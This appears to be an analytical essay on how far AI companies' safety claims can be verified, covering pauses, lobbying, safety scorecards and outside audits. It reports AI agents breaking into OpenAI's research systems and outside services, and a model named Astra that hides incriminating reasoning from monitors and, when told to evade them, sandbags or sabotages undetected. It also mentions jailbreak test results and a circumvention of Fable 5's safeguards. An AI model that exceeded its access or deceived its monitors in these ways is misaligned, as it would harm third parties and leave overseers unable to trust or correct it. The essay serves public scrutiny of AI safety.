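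Credit for holding back the model belongs to Anthropic's managers, not its safety framework. A commenter on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* quotes the model's safety report, in which Anthropic wrote that the decision "does not stem from" the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Different managers could therefore have released the model without breaking the policy. Anthropic also may not have fully followed the policy, which required it to publish a discussion of the risks when it deployed a significantly more capable model. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* accuses it of failing to do so. Anthropic treated 7 April as the deployment date, although it said many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

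### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In July 2025 the US defence department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and still refused to drop them when the department threatened to label the company a "supply-chain risk". At the end of February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced the designation, which the government normally applies to companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

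The contract was a small loss. Its maximum value was just over 1% of the $16.8 billion in revenue that Mowshowitz gives for Anthropic's third quarter of 2026, though the company was smaller in February. The designation was a much larger threat because it might have forced military suppliers to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work, and some might have dropped it altogether.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts in March. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under a separate law. The Washington case was still pending in July, according to Everything-PR's *How Anthropic Does PR*.

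The refusal brought Anthropic some benefits. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps within days, and a reputation for principle helps to recruit researchers. But there were safer ways to seek popularity than defying a government that had already threatened to punish the company. Anthropic had also published its usage policy before the dispute, so it did not invent the limits in response. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* offers a less flattering explanation, that Anthropic thinks it should have the final say over how anyone uses its models.

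Anthropic's refusal is the strongest evidence in its favour among these cases, because the company knew the likely penalty and a competitor was ready to take its place. A careless company would probably have accepted the terms. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the designation, but it said the agreement contained similar limits, so the agreement does not make OpenAI careless.

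However, it is evidence about only two limits, not all of Anthropic's military work. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised the company's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. When reporters pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about its possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system. He also said the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. That may be correct, but a company that cannot find out how a customer uses its model will have trouble enforcing any limit on that use.

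### OpenAI's training pause

OpenAI's own documents confirm that in the summer of 2026 it paused some reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. They also show that the pause began before OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical", the top rating for hacking ability.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Shut down a service used for training, after finding that AI agents had compromised its research systems |
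| After the Hugging Face break-in | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet new security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause and said that its largest planned run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
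| 1 September | Formally rated Astra Critical |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported the July shutdown, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the possible Critical rating in August. In September, OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training to strengthen its systems after the break-in. The possible rating then led to further restrictions on Astra.

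OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no total. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports experts' view that the computing power used to investigate the break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million. The delay to new models may have cost much more. Work on products continued, but smaller training runs resumed only under stricter controls, and OpenAI was still holding some back in September.

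OpenAI's two-week pause is weak evidence that the company is careful, because almost any company in its position would have stopped to secure its systems. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face and four other services, and a second break-in could have brought lawsuits and new laws. Keeping its researchers was another reason to pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort but that more of its researchers would have left without a pause.

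Holding back the largest run for longer is better evidence, because OpenAI said it wanted to establish more evidence of the models' alignment before proceeding, which goes beyond repairing a breached network. Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board after its failed attempt to remove Altman, called the pause a positive sign, and she has little reason to flatter the company. But OpenAI decided for itself when the evidence was good enough, and it restarted the run ten days after announcing the hold.

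Four days before that disclosure, Anthropic had said that it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. This should not automatically count against Anthropic. A company with good safeguards has less need to pause than one whose agents have just escaped, so judging companies by the number of times they pause would favor the one that had the accident.

OpenAI also acted voluntarily when it decided on 28 September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. It did not have to draw attention to a failed model that the public had never used. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and could keep selling it, so shelving the update probably cost far less than withholding the original would have.

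### Releases despite warnings

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected.

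OpenAI defended Astra by saying it behaved better overall than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. In another test, with OpenAI's safeguards turned off, Sol tried to break into surrounding security systems in 56% of cases and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but a model may also receive fewer flags because it is better at hiding misbehaviour. A critic writing in *GPT-6 Astra* objected to drawing broad conclusions about alignment from tests on mundane tasks, and made the same complaint about Anthropic.

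Between the warning and the release, OpenAI added monitoring and trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set designed to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol. About one in 12 still got past the refusal training, though OpenAI had other safeguards behind it. Either a careful company or one mainly worried about its launch date could have decided that this was enough. OpenAI does deserve credit for publishing the unfavourable results when it released the model.

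Anthropic's release of Fable 5 in June raised the same difficulty. Within days, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access because officials believed someone had found a way around the safeguards, and Anthropic disabled the model for everyone. The company argued that the method had exposed only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. The government later lifted the restrictions. The dispute does not show that Anthropic was reckless, but the company had relied heavily on safeguards that it had tested mostly by itself and with testers it chose.

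### Lobbying and political spending

A company can praise safety in public while lobbying against a law that would require it. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models write and follow safety plans. OpenAI opposed it that August, three months after promising in Seoul to publish a safety framework. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill would drive companies out of California. Google and Meta, which had made the same promise in Seoul, also opposed the bill. The governor vetoed it.

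The sums below come from federal lobbying filings and the groups' own announcements, except for Meta's election budget, which the New York Times reported in February 2026.

| Company or group | Position | Money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047; backed a federal bill for outside audits in 2026 | $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023 |
| Anthropic | Sought changes to SB 1047, then gave it qualified support; endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025 | $720,000 on federal lobbying in 2024; $20 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards |
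| Meta | Opposed SB 1047 | $24.4 million on federal lobbying in 2024, on all subjects; $65 million planned for state elections in 2026 |
| Leading the Future, a campaign group | Opposes separate state laws on AI | More than $100 million at its launch in 2025, from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman |

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, so the donation is weaker evidence about the company than about him. But he helps run OpenAI, and the group campaigned against a politician for proposing something close to what OpenAI had promised.

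Opposing a law does not prove that a company is careless, because a safety bill can be badly drafted. OpenAI's preference for federal rules would have been more convincing in 2024 if it had backed a federal bill with similar duties. By September 2026 it was supporting one, the FRONTIER Act. The act would require independent audits only of the top developers, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*. OpenAI's support for the act is consistent with its earlier argument, but it came when Congress was already asking about the Hugging Face break-in.

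Anthropic's spending fits its public position better, though the company may also benefit from the laws it supports. A rule requiring what Anthropic already does costs it little but may be expensive for competitors. Its position on "open" models, which anyone can download and run, also suits its business of selling access to closed ones. In July 2026 Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting open models and Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei replied that Anthropic had never called for banning open models and that less capable ones were "a public good".

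A useful check is whether a company's own framework includes any of the legal duties it lobbied against. If a company promises to test its models before release but opposes a legal duty to do so, it probably wants to remain free to stop testing.

### Calls to slow down together

In 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all said they could support slowing or pausing development of the most capable models. The Future of Life Institute found that every such call up to early summer depended on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under identical terms that others could verify. The companies did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

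In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Altman promptly supported him. Amodei also asked the US government to arrange cooperation between companies or at least permit it, because competitors that agree to hold back products may break antitrust law. Anthropic took a similar position in its October prospectus. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the industry does.

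These conditions may be a sensible answer to a collective problem. Suppose that pausing alone would cost a developer $5 billion, mostly in customers lost to competitors, and would barely reduce the danger because the others would carry on. If everyone paused, each might lose only $1 billion and the danger would fall much further. A careful company could sincerely refuse to pause alone but agree to pause with the others.

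A careless company could make the same offer because it expects never to have to keep it. If it puts the chance of a worldwide agreement at 1%, its promise to accept a $1 billion loss under such an agreement has an expected cost of only $10 million. That is a low price for looking responsible while legislators decide what to do. The offer alone therefore does little to distinguish a responsible company from a careless one.

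A company's actions to make an agreement possible are more informative. It could pay for ways to verify a pause, publish the level of danger at which it would want one, and name the competitors that would have to join. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in August that it was important to start building tools for coordination between companies and countries. In November Amodei made a more specific proposal than the earlier calls, for a law requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next. Anthropic's announcement that month of a six-week training delay was better evidence still, because the delay did not depend on anyone else agreeing.

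Critics suspect that the companies instead want "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of this in 2025, and Axios reported in December 2026 that he had made the same charge against Amodei's November plan. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because new rules could keep challengers out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI developer Cohere, called the arrangement "a cartel by another name". Gomez competes with these companies, which may bias him, but he would also be among the first to suffer if he were right.

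The charge is weaker against rules that apply only to the largest developers. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* describes Amodei's 2025 reply to Sacks, in which he said that Anthropic did not support SB 53 until the bill exempted all but the biggest companies. The FRONTIER Act has a similar limit. Such rules could still burden a small company once it grew, but they would not stop it from starting.

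An antitrust exemption is harder to defend on those grounds. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, did not expect to need one, and pointed out that airlines are already allowed to share sensitive information about safety. But a joint pause would go much further, because companies would have to agree to delay products, as cartels do. There would be less reason for suspicion if a public body decided how long the pause lasted, so that the companies could not use it to protect their prices or their lead.

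## Scoring companies on the promises they have made

A delayed launch or a refused contract is good evidence about one company, but it is hard to compare with what other companies did in other circumstances. A scorecard applies the same questions to every company. But it can turn vague promises and patchy evidence into a precise-looking number, so outsiders should know how the scorers reached that number.

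### From a promise to a score

The most detailed scorecard of AI promises covers the White House commitments of 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed. They worked in five steps:

1. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a question with a yes-or-no answer.
2. They decided what counted as evidence. They accepted only documents that a company had published about itself by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.
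3. They gave each company a 1 or a 0 on each indicator, which made 480 judgements.
4. Two of them scored every case separately, and the whole group settled the disagreements.
5. They gave every indicator the same weight, so a company's score is the percentage of the 30 that it passed.

Scorers have to make many choices when they turn a promise into a score. In the seventh commitment, for example, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product. The White House did not define "empowering", so Wang and colleagues had to define it themselves. They passed a company if its documents named such a team and indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks.

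Only Google and Inflection passed. Google had written that its Trust and Safety team carried out ethics reviews and impact assessments before launches. Inflection had written that its safety team could block malicious users and introduce safeguards. OpenAI failed because it had described a Safety and Security Committee but not a trust and safety team. Apple had a Responsible AI team but had published nothing about the team's powers.

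Two passes out of 16 is weak evidence about which companies had powerful safety teams, though it looks damning. OpenAI failed partly because of the names it gave its teams. Google's documents showed that its team reviewed launches but not that the team could stop one. Inflection passed because of a 2023 document, even though Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024.

### What the 16 companies scored

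OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The average was 52% in the paper's summary and 53.3% in its detailed results.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. They averaged 17%, and 11 scored zero. The three indicators covered security specific to the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each passed two.

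In the detailed results, the same average is 23%, not 17%. The difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company. It received full marks in the detailed results because the scorers did not think it developed frontier models, but its score is treated as zero in the 17% average. Leaving Palantir out would be fairer than either method, and gives an average of 18%.

Automatic passes also inflated the scores for helping people recognise AI-generated sound and images, which averaged 92%. Companies passed all four indicators automatically if their main models produced neither sound nor images. The eight companies whose main models did produce them averaged 84%. Half of Palantir's 14 passes were for indicators that did not apply to it.

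All 16 companies published what their models could do, which serves advertising as much as safety. The scorers gave none of them credit for helping citizens understand AI. Microsoft and OpenAI had launched a $2 million fund for AI education, but the scorers didn't count it for OpenAI because the fund's description covered the technology's capabilities and not its nature, limitations or impact. A more lenient scorer could easily have given OpenAI credit.

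The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. Early joiners of the power industry's Climate Challenge also had a better record, but here the scoring produced some of the difference. Forum membership could earn a company two of the 30 points, which is at most a fifth of the gap between members and the rest. Large companies can also afford more people to write the documents that earn points.

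A low score does not prove that a company broke its promises. In July 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who assessed AI companies for AI Lab Watch, thought that most of them were technically meeting most of the commitments, though often weakly. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, he gave the example of bug bounties. Google, Microsoft and Meta rewarded people who reported flaws, as they had promised, but their programmes excluded important problems such as ways around a model's safeguards. The commitments are so vague that strict and lenient readers can reach very different scores from the same facts.

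### How reliable the individual scores are

The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 75.6%, which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement. If each scorer had passed 53% of the cases at random, they would have agreed about half the time, so the actual rate was about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. That is respectable for such vague promises, but a difference of one or two passes between companies means little.

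The researchers published a reason for every score, so outsiders can look for mistakes. Some of the reasons seem inconsistent. Cohere failed the indicator on access to weights because it had described limits on access to its cloud systems, not specifically to its weights. Google passed because it allowed access only to staff with a business need, though the published reason does not mention weights either.

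OpenAI's first place depends on a disputed fact. It received both points for rewarding reports of flaws because it had written in a 2023 document that its bug bounty now covered problems with its models. But Stein-Perlman told Transformer a year later that the programme excluded such problems. If he was right, OpenAI should lose both points and fall from 25 to 23, behind Anthropic's 24.

Some companies also interpret their promises differently from the researchers scoring them. Meta argued that it had kept the promise to share information by publishing its models' capabilities and limitations. The researchers counted only information shared beyond what was already public, though Meta still earned most of the points through the Frontier Model Forum. When Transformer asked Meta whether it tested its models' ability to copy themselves, which the White House text names explicitly, a spokesperson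 said it tested for autonomous hacking instead, because such hacking could be a precursor to self-copying. This is a sensible defence of Meta's testing, but in making it Meta conceded that it had not run the test it promised.

Anthropic made its commitments easier to check by publishing a page that lists each one with what the company has done about it. Outsiders don't have to search hundreds of documents to find this information, though they can still disagree about whether a given action was enough.

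### How weights can reverse a ranking

Google beat Microsoft by 23 passes to 22. They scored the same on three commitments and differed on the other five.

| Commitment | Indicators | Google passed | Microsoft passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking models to find dangers | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 6 | 5 |
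| Research on societal risks | 4 | 4 | 3 |

If the eight commitments count equally, Microsoft beats Google by 74% to 72%. Google's extra pass in public reporting then counts for only a seventh of a commitment, while Microsoft's extra pass in rewarding reports of flaws counts for half of one.

Neither method is clearly right. Counting indicators gives the most weight to the promise that the scorers split into the most indicators. Counting commitments gives a promise to work on problems such as cancer the same weight as a promise to prevent the theft of a dangerous model. A ranking deserves more trust if both methods produce it, and both place OpenAI above Google.

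### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes a broader scorecard about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June. They considered lawsuits, reported harms and scores on safety tests as well as promises, so their grades reflect conduct more directly than the White House scores do.

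The Institute's staff gathered the evidence, and each expert gave letter grades in the domains they knew about. The staff converted the grades to numbers, with an A worth 4.0 and an F worth 0. They averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

| Company | Score, July 2026 | Grade, July 2026 | Grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
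| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

OpenAI's lower grade means very little. The company scored 2.28, only 0.02 below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, and the Institute's written summary still lists it as a C+.

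Meta and xAI changed places by more. Meta rose from sixth to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. It did not return the Institute's survey, for the first time since the first edition. The experts also gave it an F for current harms, citing reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of others, including minors. Without that domain, xAI would be roughly level with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

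Some of the movement in grades may come from changes in the method. The Institute added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and one new expert joined the panel. An outsider should therefore check why a grade changed before treating it as evidence that the company's behaviour changed.

The order at the top is more secure. Anthropic led in five of the six domains, and OpenAI led in the sixth, risk assessment, though both received a C+ there. Almost any choice of weights would therefore keep Anthropic ahead. Removing the information-sharing domain would also leave the top four in the same order, although companies' own documents influenced the other domains too.

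### The reviewers' discretion and the Institute's views

Within each domain, the experts could weight the indicators as they liked. This let them discount trivial indicators, but it also meant that two experts who agreed on the facts could give different grades.

The Future of Life Institute keeps each expert's grades confidential. Three experts who each give a C produce the same average as three who give an A, a C and an F, so outsiders cannot tell whether the experts agreed or sharply disagreed. Confidentiality may help the experts judge powerful companies freely, but the Institute could still publish the highest and lowest grades in each domain without revealing who gave them.

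The Institute also campaigns on AI risk. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in October 2025 a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. The Index's indicators include whether a company endorsed that statement and whether it completed the Institute's survey, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the Institute or not answering its questions.

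The effect on the ranking is probably small. These are two of ten indicators in one of six domains, so with equal weights they would make up one-thirtieth of a company's score. The Future of Life Institute's choice of experts could matter more. On the Institute's summary page, the panellist David Krueger calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Another panellist, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation.

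Strong views do not disqualify an expert, because people who know enough to grade these companies usually have opinions about them. A reader who thinks the panel exaggerates the risk of human extinction can leave out the existential safety domain, in which no company scored above a D+. The top four companies would keep the same ranks.

The survey had 35 questions on subjects such as whistleblowing and outside testing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, while the other four companies relied on what was already public. The Institute cannot verify the answers and has to assume that official statements are true. But it publishes the answers in full, so a company that gives a false one risks having its employees recognise it.

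### Disclosure and conduct

A scorecard that relies on public documents rewards companies for publishing. In the White House study, a company that guarded its model weights extremely well but kept its methods secret would have scored zero for weight security. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that only one of the eight commitments requires public reporting. The Index leaves out investment in securing weights because companies disclose so little about it.

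A score of zero may be only weak evidence that a company is careless. Suppose that 80% of careful companies and 40% of careless ones have a programme to detect insider threats, but only a quarter of the companies with a programme disclose it. If an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a given company is careful, proof that it has no programme would lower that chance to 12.5%. Learning only that it has published nothing about one would lower the chance to about 28%, because most careful companies have published nothing either.

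The opposite mistake is to give a high score to a company that writes well about its safety work but does it badly. OpenAI received full marks for attacking its own models in search of dangers, based partly on its safety report for a model called o1. The scorers ignored press reports, including a Washington Post article that Transformer summarised. The article reported that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests of another model, GPT-4o, in a week. A whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. This is one person's account of one launch, but the scorers' rules prevented them from considering it.

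The Index's experts could use journalism, which helped them compare companies' policies with their conduct. For example, they thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but lowered Meta's grade because the company had enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. Companies may have good answers to such reports, so a scorer who uses a report should also publish the company's reply.

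Scorecards can also put candid companies at a disadvantage. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to its own use of its models, admitting that staff had been using them widely for some time before the testing finished. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of that use earlier. The recommendation was fair, but companies that didn't disclose this information avoided the same criticism, even though some may have done the same or worse.

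Scorers could reduce this problem by using three marks instead of two: evidence that the company kept the promise, evidence that it did not, and no evidence. A zero in the White House study can mean either that the company broke the promise or that there is no evidence. Separating the two would give a company some credit for honesty when it admits a failure, and would show readers how much of a low score comes from a lack of evidence.

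Comparing companies across countries is harder still. Chinese developers often answer to regulators, and the Institute notes that they may make fewer voluntary commitments partly for that reason. It gave its experts a summary of Chinese rules to help them account for this. Even so, a missing public document is weaker evidence of carelessness at DeepSeek than at a company whose government relies on voluntary promises.

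### Comparing different ratings

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took the top three places in both the White House study and the Index. The two results don't fully confirm each other, because both sets of scorers read many of the same kinds of company documents. The Index also draws on other ratings. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates safety frameworks, supplied the indicators and much of the evidence for one domain, and AI Lab Watch supplied a list of safety research for another. Averaging all these ratings would count some of the evidence several times.

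The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index ranked companies very differently from the White House study. IBM came first in the index with 95 points, well ahead of the Frontier Model Forum's members. In the White House study, those members took the top six places and IBM came seventh. The index covers matters such as training data and computing power, which large developers often keep secret for commercial reasons. The two rankings could both be right, because a company can be fairly open about its safety tests and very secretive about everything else.

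Checking a single clear promise can be more informative than any of these averages. Seven of the nine companies in the Index were among the first to sign the Seoul commitments, and so promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had published one by June 2026, but that Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu) had not, 16 months after the deadline.

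Counting the companies that have published the framework they promised takes hardly any judgement, but it ignores the quality of those frameworks. xAI published one, yet the experts gave it a D for safety frameworks, partly because its framework didn't connect breaching a threshold to a decision about release. The experts also gave companies without a framework some credit for having signed safety commitments. For Mistral and Z.ai, those commitments included the promise to publish a framework.

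## Testing claims through outside audit and evaluation

People who score companies from public documents often cannot tell a company that does nothing from one that keeps its work private. An auditor who can read the company's records and question its staff has a better chance of telling them apart. How much to trust the auditor's conclusion depends on what the auditor saw and what the auditor stood to lose by reaching an unfavourable one.

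### What an examiner needs

A developer might claim that no more than 50 of its employees can copy its model weights. To check this, an examiner first needs criteria that settle, for example, whether contractors count as employees and whether "can copy" includes people who could give themselves permission. The examiner then gathers evidence, perhaps by reviewing access logs and trying to reach the weights from an ordinary staff account, and reaches a conclusion with a stated level of confidence. The examiner must also be independent of the developer, since otherwise the company is just vouching for its own claim.

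Most safety claims lack criteria that an auditor can check. Two honest examiners could read the same logs and disagree about whether a company's security is "strong", but they should agree on how many people have access.

Accountants offer two levels of confidence under ISAE 3000, the international standard for this kind of work. For reasonable assurance, the examiner does enough work to make a wrong conclusion unlikely and states an opinion that the claim is correct. For limited assurance, the examiner does less, mainly asking questions and looking for figures that seem odd, and reports only that nothing suggested the claim was wrong. An examiner who hardly looked could honestly report the same thing, so readers of a limited assurance report need to know what work the examiner did.

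Passing an audit is stronger evidence that a safety report is sound when the audit catches more errors. In a hypothetical set of 100 reports, 50 contain a serious error. An audit that catches 90% of the errors passes the 50 sound reports and 5 flawed ones, so 9% of the reports it passes are flawed. If it catches only 40%, it passes 30 flawed reports, and the share rises to 38%. If an auditor never reports errors, every report passes, and readers learn nothing from the result.

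Testing a model is different from auditing a company. A tester gives the model tasks and measures what it does, which sometimes requires no more access than a customer has. An auditor checks whether the company ran the tests it promised on the model it released, and whether anyone acted on the results. Outsiders need both, because a company can ignore its own rules even if its model does well in tests, or follow every rule while relying on tests that miss the main danger.

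### The Gujarat experiment

Industrial plants in Gujarat, India, had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

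They followed 473 plants for two years. For about half, chosen at random, they changed the auditors' terms:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A common pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so the plant no longer did.
- Other technicians went back and repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

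The remaining plants continued to hire their own auditors, who reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. If both figures describe the same plants, 93 out of every 100 passed and at least 52 of those should have failed. A plant that passed therefore had at most a 44% chance of being within the limit, compared with 41% for all plants in the group.

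Under the new terms, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less, about a fifth of the typical variation between plants, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the terms of the work mattered more than the character or skill of the people doing it. The experiment doesn't show which of the new terms mattered most, because the treated plants got all of them together. The terms probably depend on each other. Random assignment and payment from a common pool remove the auditor's reason to please the plant, but an auditor might still make up numbers to save time, and the repeat measurements discourage that.

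The plants had a reason to respond because the regulator could shut down heavy polluters. More checking does not always help as much. In a separate experiment in Gujarat, the same four economists found that doubling the rate of government inspections improved compliance only slightly.

### When an audit becomes a ritual

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, made the best-known case against relying on audits in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors cannot watch all the work of a large organisation, so they check its internal controls. Managers learn what the auditors look for and produce records that are easy to check. Outsiders take comfort from the finished audit, though nobody has checked whether the work itself was any good. Power called these audits "rituals of verification", and observed that when one fails, people tend to demand more auditing.

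This could easily happen with AI safety frameworks. An auditor might confirm that a risk committee met before every launch and signed the right form, without learning whether the committee had ever changed anything. Power's objection applies less to the Gujarat auditors because they measured the pollution itself, and someone else could measure it again.

AI auditors can get some of that protection by repeating part of the work. They could rerun a company's test on the same model, or pick three launches at random and find out what happened to every objection staff raised. Either check would take longer than reading the minutes, but a company would find it much harder to satisfy with paperwork.

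### Proposals for auditing AI companies

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and dozens of colleagues set out an early programme for testing AI developers' claims. AI companies had published many ethical principles by then, but outsiders had little way to check whether the companies followed them. Brundage and his colleagues asked developers to make "verifiable claims", statements precise enough for evidence and argument to show how likely they are to be true. They proposed three kinds of tools: institutions such as third-party audits, software that records how a developer built and used a system, and hardware that helps measure computing power.

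*Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 paper that Brundage also led, covers frontier AI companies and assumes that auditors will see confidential information. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels. The first is an audit of a particular system over a limited period. At the fourth, auditors would check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tried to deceive them. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

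The levels are useful because they require auditors to state how much they have taken on trust. An auditor who accepts the company's own data can catch honest mistakes and weak arguments, but not forged records. In 2025, after reviewing an Anthropic report on sabotage, the evaluator METR acknowledged that its practices would not be robust to a developer that tried to game the review.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR worries that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies in the strict sense. Cotra points out that the companies do not make standard claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and good scores may only show that training taught the model to do well on the test.

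An outside expert can offer a second opinion on a claim such as "the risk of catastrophe is low", but has no agreed standard for judging it. Narrower claims are easier to audit. An auditor can already check how many people have access to a model's weights, or whether a company finished its tests before release.

### METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 and all weaker Anthropic models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the wording of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

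METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including results from METR's own tests. It was right to judge the conclusion separately from the argument for it, because a company that reaches the correct answer by a poor argument may reach the wrong one next time. METR also published its original review alongside a version that took account of Anthropic's expected corrections, so readers could see the mistakes as well as the fixes.

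In October METR published a lighter review of one section of the next Risk Report, from August. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it but did neither, and the three reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

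Anthropic deserves credit for that, but a company's veto over publication makes even a published review less informative, because outsiders can't tell how many others the company has blocked.

### The November assessment

METR had much better access for its next project, which tried to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Such a speedup matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may have less time to find problems in each one.

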